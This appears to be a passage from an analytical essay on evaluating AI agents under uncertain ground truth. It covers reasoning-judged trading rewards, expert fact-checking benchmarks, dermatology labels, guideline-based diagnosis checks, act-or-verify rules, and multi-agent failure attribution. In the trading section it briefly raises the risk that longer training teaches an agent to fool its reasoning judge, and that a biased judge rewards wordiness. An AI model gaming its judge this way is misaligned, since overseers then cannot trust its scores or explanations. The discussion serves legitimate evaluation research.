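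Adding the reasoning score to the reward prevented the collapse. In China, the agent trained on the asymmetric reward had the highest reasoning score and earned about as much as the one trained on returns alone. This is a gain for anyone who has to read the explanations, but it counts against the theory behind the reward. If well-grounded reasoning identified the true part of the return, the agent with a score of 0.974 should have earned more than the one with a score of 0.437. Their returns differed by only 0.1 points.

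Sun and colleagues also claim that the asymmetric reward generalizes better to other markets, because the agent trained with it beat the other two trained agents in the US. But the untrained Qwen3-8B earned more than all three. Its lead of 1.6 points is well within the spread between runs, so the results don't show whether training helped or hurt. The asymmetric reward's lead of 2.7 points over training on returns alone is only about 1.4 standard errors. The agent trained with the asymmetric reward also had practically the same reasoning score in the US as the untrained model, so the improvement in its reasoning in China did not extend to the US.

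The best evidence that the check affects returns comes from a weaker version of it, in which the judge read the whole briefing instead of extracts. With that version, the agent trained on the asymmetric reward earned 26.5 percent in China over these months, less than the untrained model and 11 points less than the agent trained on returns alone, without a check.

### Five runs through the same four months

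Repeating the training five times shows how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how they depend on the market, since all five agents traded in the same four months. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found the same limit. Of the 23 trial counts reported in those papers, 13 covered only repeated runs of one set-up. The median test lasted 12 months, so four months is short even for this field.

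A good reason for the short test is that a longer one on earlier years would have let Qwen3-8B rely partly on its memory of the market. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compared periods with similar market conditions before and after a model's release. It reports that all the trading agents it tested did markedly worse in the later period, which suggests that they had partly been remembering the market.

Four months is still too short to establish skill. Investors often measure performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, expressed per year. Multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of years gives roughly how many standard errors the average excess return is above zero. Even a true ratio of 2, which is excellent, gives only about 1.2 standard errors after four months. With a ratio of 0.6, it takes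 about eleven years to reach two standard errors. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) concludes that certifying a moderate advantage takes decades of new data or many separate bets.

Over these four months, both indices had higher Sharpe ratios than every version of Qwen3-8B. The Chinese index scored 3.31, compared with 3.04 for the agent trained on the asymmetric reward, and the US index scored 2.42, compared with 1.95. Differences this small mean little over four months, but the agents' lower ratios show that their higher returns came with more risk.

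An agent can also beat an index just by holding a different kind of share. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of the US market. In the median run, 78 percent of the return came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth or recent winners. No run had a statistically significant return from choosing particular shares. Wang cites an earlier benchmark with a similar finding for Chinese shares. Sun and colleagues subtract the index's return in training but don't separate out these styles, so their agents may have learned to favour a style that did well in 2025.

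### Grounded reasons and good reasons

The grade helps only if the judge can recognize unsound reasoning. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) gives some evidence that judges can. Three model judges graded the reasons that agents gave for cryptocurrency trades on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary explanations averaged 4.35, and deliberately wordy, confident and wrong ones averaged 1.44. But correct explanations of at most 60 tokens averaged only 1.54. A trading reward that relied on a judge with this bias would treat profits from brief, sound reasoning as luck and teach the agent to write more.

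Sun and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human readers. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) made such a comparison for predicting court rulings, where outcomes are also uncertain. Its three model judges agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. That average is a poor standard because the humans barely agreed among themselves. Still, the result shows that agreement between model judges can come from habits they share.

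Even a perfect judge of reasoning couldn't guarantee good recommendations, because reasoning can be faithful to the evidence and still be wrong about the share. In a trace that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the agent is assigned to look for distressed companies with new management and falling debt. According to its briefing, Webtoon's earnings beat analysts' estimates by 145 percent, and those of G. Willi-Food, a food company, rose by 570 percent. The agent cites these figures correctly and notes repeatedly that the briefing contains nothing about new management or debt, but it still recommends both shares, and three others, as possible turnarounds. A strict judge should mark down the leap from good earnings to a turnaround. But even a sound argument from those earnings could fail, because other investors had read the same reports and may already have pushed up the prices.

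Wang's results suggest that this matters in practice. All five models that traded more than a few times favoured shares with positive news, which is a well-grounded reason to buy. But the news scores had almost no correlation (0.004) with how the shares performed relative to the market over the next five days. In further tests with two models, the agents earned as much without the headlines as with them.

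Other evidence also shows that better reasoning doesn't always come with higher profits. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest reasoning score in *Trade-R1*'s US test but the highest return. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five models beat an expert benchmark for profit, although the quality of their reasoning varied widely. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) varied how much three models reasoned about the same 100 US shares during 2024. More reasoning changed the models' picks but brought no reliable gain after costs.

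Another weakness of the high score in China is that the researchers measured it with the same check they had used as a reward. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step and acknowledge that longer training might teach the agent to fool the judge. They could test their main assumption by grading the untrained model's picks and checking whether the well-grounded ones earned more over many months, but they don't report such a comparison. For the agent trained on the asymmetric reward, the average score was 0.966 on losing picks and 0.974 overall, so by then the score was of little use for telling winning picks from losing ones.

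## Diagnoses and research claims on which experts are unsure

Many diagnoses and scientific claims can be checked only against expert opinion, and the experts may disagree or all be wrong. By contrast, a share's return is mostly luck, but nobody disputes what it was. Researchers usually reduce the experts' opinions to one label per case and mark AI systems against it, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A doctor may also have to act on an agent's diagnosis before the experts agree.

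### Specialists tested on planted errors

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists can check long research reports written by AI agents. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. Each proposed six research questions and chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged whether the literature supported each of 40 important or risky claims per report.

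About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of these, the researchers had put an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they got only 87 of 143 right (60.8 percent).

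Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so the results don't show that experts are wrong about 40 percent of ordinary claims. Someone who rejected all 143 would have scored 84 percent. The specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. Only 27 percent of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who mostly trusts a report will therefore be right about most of its claims but miss many of the errors she was hired to find.

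Asking several specialists about each claim would help, but few people know a narrow field well enough, and one claim can take hours to check.

### Letting a model dispute the label

Huang and colleagues propose *audit-then-score*, which starts with the specialists' labels, each with a written reason. A checking agent gives its own verdict on every claim and submits evidence where it disagrees with a label. An auditor, who can be a specialist or another agent, compares the two arguments and changes the label if the checking agent's is stronger. After the audit, the researchers score the checking agent against the corrected labels.

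They ran three rounds of this with increasingly capable agents and the specialists as auditors. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 percent to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 of their wrong verdicts after reading the agent's case and abandoned only four correct ones. They also kept their correct verdicts on 19 claims where the agent was wrong. Comparing two arguments is probably easier than finding the evidence from scratch. But each round also gave the specialists another look at disputed claims, so the agents may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

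The specialist and the agent were both wrong on another 16 claims, and those labels stayed wrong in that round. The method sends only disagreements to the auditor, so it can't catch a shared error until a better agent disputes the label.

Reviewing only disagreements can also overstate the agent's accuracy. Suppose the agent agrees with 85 of 100 labels, and the auditor finds it was right on 10 of the other 15. Its score rises to 95. If five of the labels it agreed with were also wrong, its true accuracy is 90, but nobody has checked those five. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' test of their checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. After they reviewed the disagreements, the agent's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but this kind of review could only raise the score.

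On the new benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for the best rival research agent and 58.5 percent for the best conventional fact-checker. DeepFact-Eval had an advantage because two versions of it had proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated corrections can gradually fit a benchmark to the tendencies of the agents that propose them. They plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5 percent of its verdicts.

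The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, about two-thirds of the effort went into the first labels, and the number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round. Agents might take over some of the auditing. When one agent audited another, the result was more accurate than the audited agent alone, and it mattered little whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. This suggests that accuracy was limited more by the evidence the agents had found than by their ability to judge it.

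### Keeping the dermatologists' disagreement

Audit-then-score works when more reading can settle a dispute. With a photograph of a patient's skin, there may be nothing more to read. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied a dataset in which dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought each set of photographs might show, out of 419 possibilities. For one growth, six dermatologists gave these answers:

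| Dermatologist | Likeliest | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus | – |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Melanoma, melanocytic nevus or bruising | – |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic nevus |

The usual way to get one label from such lists is to give a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied conditions all get full points, hemangioma gets 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The label would therefore be hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, even though five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and only four listed hemangioma.

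Stutz and colleagues treat the lists as evidence about how plausible each condition is. They use a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, based on the lists. In some draws, melanoma is more probable than hemangioma. They score an AI model against the most probable condition in each draw and average the results. To measure how certain the label is, they take the condition that ranks first most often and calculate the share of draws in which it does.

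In this case, model A's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. Scoring against hemangioma alone would give the two models the same mark. Averaged over the draws, A scored 70 percent and B 100 percent. A second statistical model gave A 52 percent, so the result also depends on how the researchers combine the dermatologists' lists. They also have to choose how much to trust each dermatologist, and because no setting is clearly right, they report results for a range of settings.

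For at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition was clearly uncertain. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, which is enough to reverse a narrow lead. When Stutz and colleagues required a model to name exactly the two or three most plausible conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed. A developer who chose a model by the usual score could therefore pick one whose second and third suggestions are poor, which matters to a patient who reads all three.

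Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most disputed cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or unclear pictures, and only a few cases to mistakes. Asking more dermatologists would therefore give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but it would not make the diagnosis much clearer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that on very uncertain cases an expert may score no better than someone who guesses. If dermatologists are evenly split between two conditions and the label is whichever got one more vote, an expert who chooses one of the two will match the label about half the time, as would someone who picked between them at random.

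If a dataset keeps only the experts' combined label, AI models can't be compared with individual experts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to make this comparison. It started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had each found clear enough to judge, but could reconstruct their separate diagnoses from the public data for only 78. Those 78 cases had more possible diagnoses than the 240 it had to leave out, and the dermatologists were less confident about them.

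A label based on the distribution of expert opinions would still have been confident and wrong if all six dermatologists had overlooked melanoma. A laboratory test might settle that case, but some diseases have no such test. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on endometriosis, says that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often point to different conclusions about the same patient. It proposes labels that record these differences as a probability. This shows uncertainty that a yes or no would hide, but the doctor must still decide whether 60 percent is enough to operate.

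### A running probability for one diagnosis

Several opinions per case are also expensive, especially for a hospital that uses an agent to save doctors' time. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) instead uses clinical guidelines, which experts have already written. Its method, GLEAN, compares each step of an agent's trace with the guidelines for the agent's final diagnosis, and uses the comparisons to estimate the probability that the diagnosis is right.

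The idea comes from Bayes' rule. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability, after *t* steps, that the diagnosis is right. Each step changes the logarithm of the odds by an amount *e*<sub>t</sub>:

log(*p*<sub>t</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)) = log(*p*<sub>t−1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>t−1</sub>)) + *e*<sub>t</sub>.

Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the step's probability if the diagnosis is right divided by its probability if the diagnosis is wrong. If the odds start even and a blood result is three times as likely when the diagnosis is right as when it is wrong, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If the next finding is only half as likely when the diagnosis is right, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent.

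Nobody can calculate these likelihoods for a trace full of notes and test requests, so GLEAN estimates the evidence in four stages:

1. A search finds guidelines that match the final diagnosis, usually three.
2. A model judge reads each step and answers whether it follows each guideline. The rating *s* is the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no".
3. GLEAN converts the ratings to log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) and adds them up over the steps, halving the weight of earlier steps each time. With several guidelines, it does this for both the average and the lowest rating.
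4. A logistic regression, fitted to 100 traces whose diagnoses are known to be right or wrong, turns the totals into a probability.

Suppose there is one guideline and the ratings for four steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95. The total is 2.20 after the first step and falls to 0.25 after the second, because the agent's examination of the patient doesn't fit the guideline. It then rises to 1.51 and 3.70 as the blood tests and scan support the diagnosis.

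Zhang and colleagues give each step half the weight of the next because an agent knows little at the start. In a four-step trace, the last step then has 53 percent of the weight and the first has 7 percent. An early misreading that shapes everything afterwards may barely affect the total if the later steps look sound. GLEAN also chooses its guidelines by the final diagnosis, so it can only check a trace after it is finished, though it can do so before anyone treats the patient.

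If the probability is too close to even, GLEAN runs two further checks. One adds another guideline, and the other finds guidelines for rival diagnoses and lowers the rating of any step that also fits them. This correction is small. A step rated 0.90 for both the agent's diagnosis and a rival drops to 0.85. Neither check orders another medical test, so they can show that the existing evidence is weak but can't provide new evidence about the patient.

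### Results on three abdominal diseases

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis (inflammation of the bowel, gallbladder or pancreas). The agent could ask for examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis. For each of two open models, the researchers used 2,000 traces, half with the right diagnosis and half with a wrong one.

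The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen3-30B. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second number is the Brier score (lower is better).

| Check | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.785 / 0.249 | 0.738 / 0.293 | 0.751 / 0.282 |
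| The same, with a guideline | 0.858 / 0.192 | 0.790 / 0.271 | 0.859 / 0.184 |
| Agreement among 16 attempts | 0.913 / 0.161 | 0.849 / 0.153 | 0.823 / 0.210 |
| Reward model trained on the same 100 traces | 0.823 / 0.238 | 0.833 / 0.215 | 0.715 / 0.267 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.915 / 0.126 | 0.889 / 0.131 | 0.837 / 0.170 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.979 / 0.063 | 0.956 / 0.079 | 0.890 / 0.135 |
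| GLEAN, three guidelines and further checks | 0.986 / 0.045 | 0.958 / 0.075 | 0.906 / 0.119 |

GLEAN separated right from wrong diagnoses better than every alternative when it used three guidelines. With only one guideline, it did about as well as measuring agreement among 16 attempts on diverticulitis, and worse than the simple guideline check on pancreatitis. The further checks helped less than the additional guidelines.

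The Brier scores exaggerate GLEAN's advantage, because most of the rival methods' probabilities were not adjusted using the 100 labelled traces. In tests of GLEAN's parts on the smaller model, fitting the regression improved the Brier score from 0.237 to 0.155 but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.855 to 0.857. A similar adjustment would probably have improved the rivals' Brier scores too. The gains in AUROC came mainly from the guidelines, which raised it from 0.694 to 0.794, and from adding up the evidence over the steps, which raised it to 0.855.

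The scores can also help choose between diagnoses. Using GLEAN to pick one of Qwen3-30B's 16 attempts at each case raised accuracy from 58.9 to 78.3 percent, while picking the most common answer gave 70.0 percent.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 traces alongside GLEAN's scores and rated its usefulness 4.67 out of 5 on average. One remarked that the scores showed where to look. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't establish that the scores helped the clinicians catch more mistakes.

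A hospital would have to refit the regression to its own cases before using the probabilities, because they depend on how often the agent is right. If the 100 labelled traces were also half right and half wrong, a score of 80 percent means the evidence favours the diagnosis by 4 to 1. With the same evidence, the probability that the diagnosis is correct would be about 97 percent for an agent that is normally right nine times in ten, and 50 percent for one that is right one time in five.

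GLEAN's labels may also be wrong, because it counts a diagnosis as right if the diagnosis matches the hospital's records. The regression would learn any systematic errors in those records. In the main tests, the judge and the agent were the same model, so both might misread a scan report in the same way. The guidelines can't correct that mistake, because they describe how diverticulitis generally looks on a scan and contain nothing about the individual patient's scan.

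### Whether to act, check or abstain

GLEAN triggers further checks whenever a diagnosis is uncertain enough, whatever the doctor plans to do. But a doctor who is 80 percent sure might reasonably give a patient fluids straight away and ask for another scan before operating. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how the choice between acting and checking first should depend on the consequences. It covers agents that remember facts from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address saved 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably use that address to send printed documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

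Suppose the action depends on a premise that has a probability *p* of being false. Acting on a false premise costs *θ*, abstaining costs *κ*, and a check costs *c* and gives the right answer with probability *r*. The expected costs are:

- act now: *pθ*;
- abstain: *κ*;
- check, then act only if the check confirms the premise: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*θ* + [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]*κ*.

The middle term of the last formula is the cost of acting on a false premise that the check confirmed, and the bracketed expression is the chance that the check rejects the premise. If *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.9, *κ* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, the check rejects the premise 26 percent of the time, and the third cost is 0.31 + 0.02*θ*.

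| Loss from a wrong action | Act now | Abstain | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | Act |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.41 | Check |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1 | 0.71 | Check |
| 36 | 7.20 | 1 | 1.03 | Abstain |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1 | 1.31 | Abstain |

Checking is the best choice when the loss is between about 1.7 and 34.5. After a confirming check, the premise still has a 2.7 percent chance of being false, because the check wrongly confirms false premises 10 percent of the time. If the loss is above 37, that remaining risk makes abstaining better than acting whatever the check finds, so there is no reason to check. Between 34.5 and 37, a confirming check would justify acting, but the average benefit is too small to make checking worthwhile.

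A check is worth doing only if it could change the decision. If the loss is 5 and the agent will act whatever the check shows, its expected loss stays at 1.00, and it has also used resources on the check. The check lowers the estimated risk when it confirms the premise and raises it when it doesn't, but these changes cancel out on average.

A more reliable checker makes checking worthwhile for much larger losses. If the checker were right 99 percent of the time, checking would be worthwhile for losses up to about 372. If we instead added a second, independent checker as reliable as the original checker, confirmation from both would justify acting for losses up to about 325. If the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the original, its confirmation adds no information and the limit stays at 37.

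The water utility's engineer can also use the rule to work out what a second reading of the vibration log is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the planner misread the log. The expected cost of waiting until April is 0.8 × £16,000 + 0.2 × £60,000, or £24,800, so she should approve the plan if she can't check it. If a colleague whose judgement is right 90 percent of the time reads the log first, and she replaces the pump when he finds a mistake, the expected cost falls to £20,520. The second reading is therefore worth up to about £4,300.

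### Fewer checks in simulated tests

Wang and colleagues built this rule into a program that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. In ToolSandbox, which simulates phone functions such as messages and contacts, they changed some facts after the agent had stored them. An agent that always acted did harm in 66.7 percent of cases. An agent that checked everything still did harm in 23.7 percent, probably because it had no way to check some facts and some checks gave wrong answers.

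With the new rule, measured harm from the decisions was zero, and the agent carried out every safe action it had originally proposed. A fixed checking policy with the same information was just as safe, but its checks cost more, averaging 1.84 per case compared with 1.22 for the new rule. The agent carried out an approved action in only 44 percent of all cases, including the many in which the proposed action was unsafe. The overall rate of harm was 7 percent once the researchers counted mistakes in the agent's plans, which checking its memory couldn't prevent.

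In a second environment, AppWorld, a simplified version of the program again reduced the resources used for checking, by 21 percent, but the other results were less reassuring. The simplified program allowed harmful actions in 7.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.4 percent for the fixed policy, a difference of one case out of 190. The agent completed 28 percent of its tasks with the simplified program, 30.5 percent with the fixed policy and 35.5 percent when it always acted.

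The rule needs numbers that are hard to get when the right answer is unclear. In the worked example, with a loss of 20, checking is best if the premise has a 20 percent chance of being false, but abstaining is better if the chance is 40 percent. If six dermatologists can't agree whether a growth is melanoma, their estimates may easily differ by that much. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance from past cases in which the simulator showed whether the memory was right, and they acknowledge that someone must supply the losses by hand where the environment doesn't define them. A hospital would have to find past cases with diagnoses it trusts and decide how many unnecessary operations are as bad as one missed cancer.

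## Finding which agent caused a failure

After a group of agents has failed, the people in charge know that the result is wrong, but not which agent went wrong or when. Researchers call the task of finding out *failure attribution*. Engineers need this information to repair the system, and developers need it for training, because an outcome reward penalizes every agent in a failed run, including those that did their part well.

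### Labels for 184 failed runs

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can find the agent that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures by 127 systems of agents, all on questions that require web searches or other tools. For most of the questions, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team and chose each agent's name, instructions and tools. These runs have at most ten steps. The other runs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents with fixed jobs, such as browsing the web or reading files.

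Three experts on AI agents divided the logs between them. For each failure, they named one responsible agent and one step. They marked 15 to 30 percent of their labels as uncertain. All three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked each other's work. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. To judge a failed web search, for example, an annotator had to visit the same pages and find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

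Often several agents had made mistakes, and the annotators had to pick the most serious one. Zhang and colleagues admit that this choice can be subjective. The three annotators talked until they agreed, so their unanimous labels don't represent three independent opinions. As with the dermatologists' lists, a single label doesn't show how far the experts differed.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o as the auditor and tried three methods. In the first, it read the whole log and named the agent and step at fault. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left. The table shows how often GPT-4o matched the experts' labels without being given the right answer to the question.

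| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

The abstract reports a best accuracy of 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step, but these results come from different methods. The method that identified the agent best read the whole log at once, while the one that identified the step best went through the log step by step. Both figures are averages over short and long logs, and over tests with and without access to the right answer.

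On the short logs, every method found the step that caused the failure less often than random guessing. When GPT-4o also had the right answer to the question, its step-by-step accuracy on these logs rose to 25.5 percent. On the long logs it fell slightly, from 8.8 to 7.0 percent, a difference of one log. An auditor who has the right answer knows where the run should have ended, but in a run of 100 steps that is little help in finding where it went wrong.

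The step-by-step method works less well on long logs, partly because one false alarm ends the search. If the auditor wrongly flags 10 percent of sound steps and the real mistake is at step 30, its chance of reaching that step is only 5 percent. Halving has a similar weakness. A log of 100 steps takes about seven choices, and an auditor with an 80 percent chance of making each one correctly has only a 21 percent chance of getting all seven right. An auditor that reads the whole log at once avoids both problems and can compare the agents' conduct, but it may miss details in a long text, like the judge in *Trade-R1*.

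The methods can also be combined. When GPT-4o read the whole log to pick the agent at fault and then went through that agent's work step by step, it found the step that caused the failure in 12.3 percent of the long logs. This meant processing almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

An engineer may only need to know roughly where to start reading. Given the whole log, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled mistake in 43 percent of the long logs. But random guesses find the exact step 4.2 percent of the time, so they could come within five steps, a range of eleven steps, up to 46 percent of the time.

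Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding up the verdicts over many failures. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. These totals could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts are wrong. However, a method that always blamed the web-browsing agent would pass the same test, and the study compares its methods only with random guesses.

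### Fuller records and newer models

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. This matters when agents depend on each other's summaries. The utility's sub-agent, rewarded for brevity, left out an odd vibration reading, and nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether the planner ignored the reading or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably identify the agent at fault from such logs in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases. Some of the labels may therefore be guesses that even a perfect auditor would fail to match.

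Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a programming agent whose planning and editing functions they treat as separate parts. An auditor based on GPT-4o, which could look up any step, identified the part that caused the failure in 66 percent of cases and the step in 30 percent. With only the outputs and not the inputs, the figures were 54 and 17 percent.

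The annotators' first-round labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It is unclear how many runs these scores cover, because the annotators divided the runs evenly between them in that round, and measuring agreement requires at least two labels per run.

Early mistakes were much harder to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the auditor found 8 percent of the failures that began early, 19 percent of those that began in the middle and 52 percent of those that began late. Late failures tend to leave visible evidence, such as two web pages that conflict, while a poor plan at the start may cause no trouble for many steps. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early.

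Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4 percent of the short logs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 percent of the long ones. Opus 5 was best at naming the agent. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long logs would be a single log. Zheng and colleagues call the large models' advantage on long logs modest, but the best small model reached only 10.7 percent.

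A model trained specifically for the task can do better still. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents one that treats a run as a network of steps and agents. On another benchmark, TracerTraj, it found the step that caused the failure in 63.3 percent of runs, compared with 18 to 33 percent for general models that had only received instructions. The benchmark's traces come from an earlier project that labelled them by replaying runs and planting faults. A model trained on such traces may partly learn what planted faults look like, which would help it less with natural ones.

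| Benchmark | Best auditor for the agent | Best auditor for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | Opus 5, 66.7% | GPT-5.6 Terra, 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs | Opus 5, 82.1% | Opus 4.8, 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, with replay | GPT-4o, 66.7% | GPT-4o, 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon, 81.0% | ASCon, 63.3% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the runs, labels and auditors all differ. Even the best auditors miss the labelled step in more than a third of runs, and in about 60 percent of the long runs in Who&When.

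Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models' internal activity can reveal mistakes that their answers miss. They fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity at the end of each step to score how likely that step is to be the mistake. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe identified the right step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, compared with 14.3 percent for the best of three ways of prompting the model. When they strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the mistake and the parts that produced the answer, the model's own answers identified the right step in 30.2 percent.

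The researchers conclude that the models encode which agent caused the failure but don't name it in their answers. The second experiment supports this, but the probe's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on labelled logs and may have learned which positions or kinds of agent annotators tend to blame. Training a probe on only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the score comes from these patterns. The researchers also fitted probes at two places in every layer, and if they picked the best of these dozens of probes by its score on 63 logs, that would inflate the result.

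### The same failure with two culprits

All of these scores depend on what people count as the cause. Suppose the water utility divides its planning among four agents, which take six steps. The vibration log implies a 15 percent chance of a breakdown, but the finished plan gives 4 percent and recommends leaving the pump in place.

| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step have saved the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
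|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner assigns the work | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The log reader reports a 4 percent chance | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The cost agent compares the expected losses | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 4 | The planner drafts the recommendation | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 5 | The checker approves it without opening the log | Yes | No |
| 6 | The planner sends it to the engineer | Nothing to correct | No |

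Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Steps 2 and 5 both qualify here, so they would choose step 2 and blame the log reader. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. The checker could still have caught the misreading after step 2, so they would choose step 5 and blame the checker. An auditor that blamed the log reader would therefore be marked correct only on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

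Both definitions can give strange results. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the same misreading would be the log reader's fault if the utility had never added an agent to check its work.

The wording of the definition in Who&When can make a harmless mistake count as the decisive error, because the steps after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose the planner harmlessly misspelt the pump's name at step 1. If the auditor corrects the spelling and then assumes that every later agent works correctly, the run succeeds and the misspelling becomes the decisive error. The definition makes sense only if the later agents react to the correction as they normally would, including by making mistakes.

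Blaming a single agent can also mislead whoever repairs the system. If the log reader makes a mistake in 10 percent of runs and the checker misses 20 percent of those mistakes, 2 percent of runs fail. Halving either rate halves the failures, so the utility should improve whichever agent is cheaper to improve, even if the other was labeled as the cause.

The utility could instead measure how much each step reduced the chance of success. Suppose the checker normally catches 80 percent of misreadings and nothing else goes wrong. The misreading then lowers the chance of success from 100 to 80 percent, and the skipped check lowers it from 80 percent to zero. If the checker catches only 10 percent, the misreading accounts for 90 of the 100 percentage points. Chai and colleagues used this change in expected reward as the ideal score for a stretch of research. It is just as hard to observe here.

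### What a replay can show

Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a log of a single run doesn't show. The annotators in both studies had to infer it from reading the logs. An engineer could measure it by restarting the system from a chosen step many times and counting how often it succeeded. For the definition in Who&When, she would correct the log reader's report and let the other agents continue. For the one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, she would leave the misreading in place and count how often the checker caught it.

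Even many replays can't establish that failure was inevitable. If none of ten replays succeeds, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of 100 succeeds, it could still be as high as 3 percent. Language models choose their words partly at random, so there is nearly always a small chance of recovery. Someone has to decide how small that chance must be before a failure counts as inevitable.

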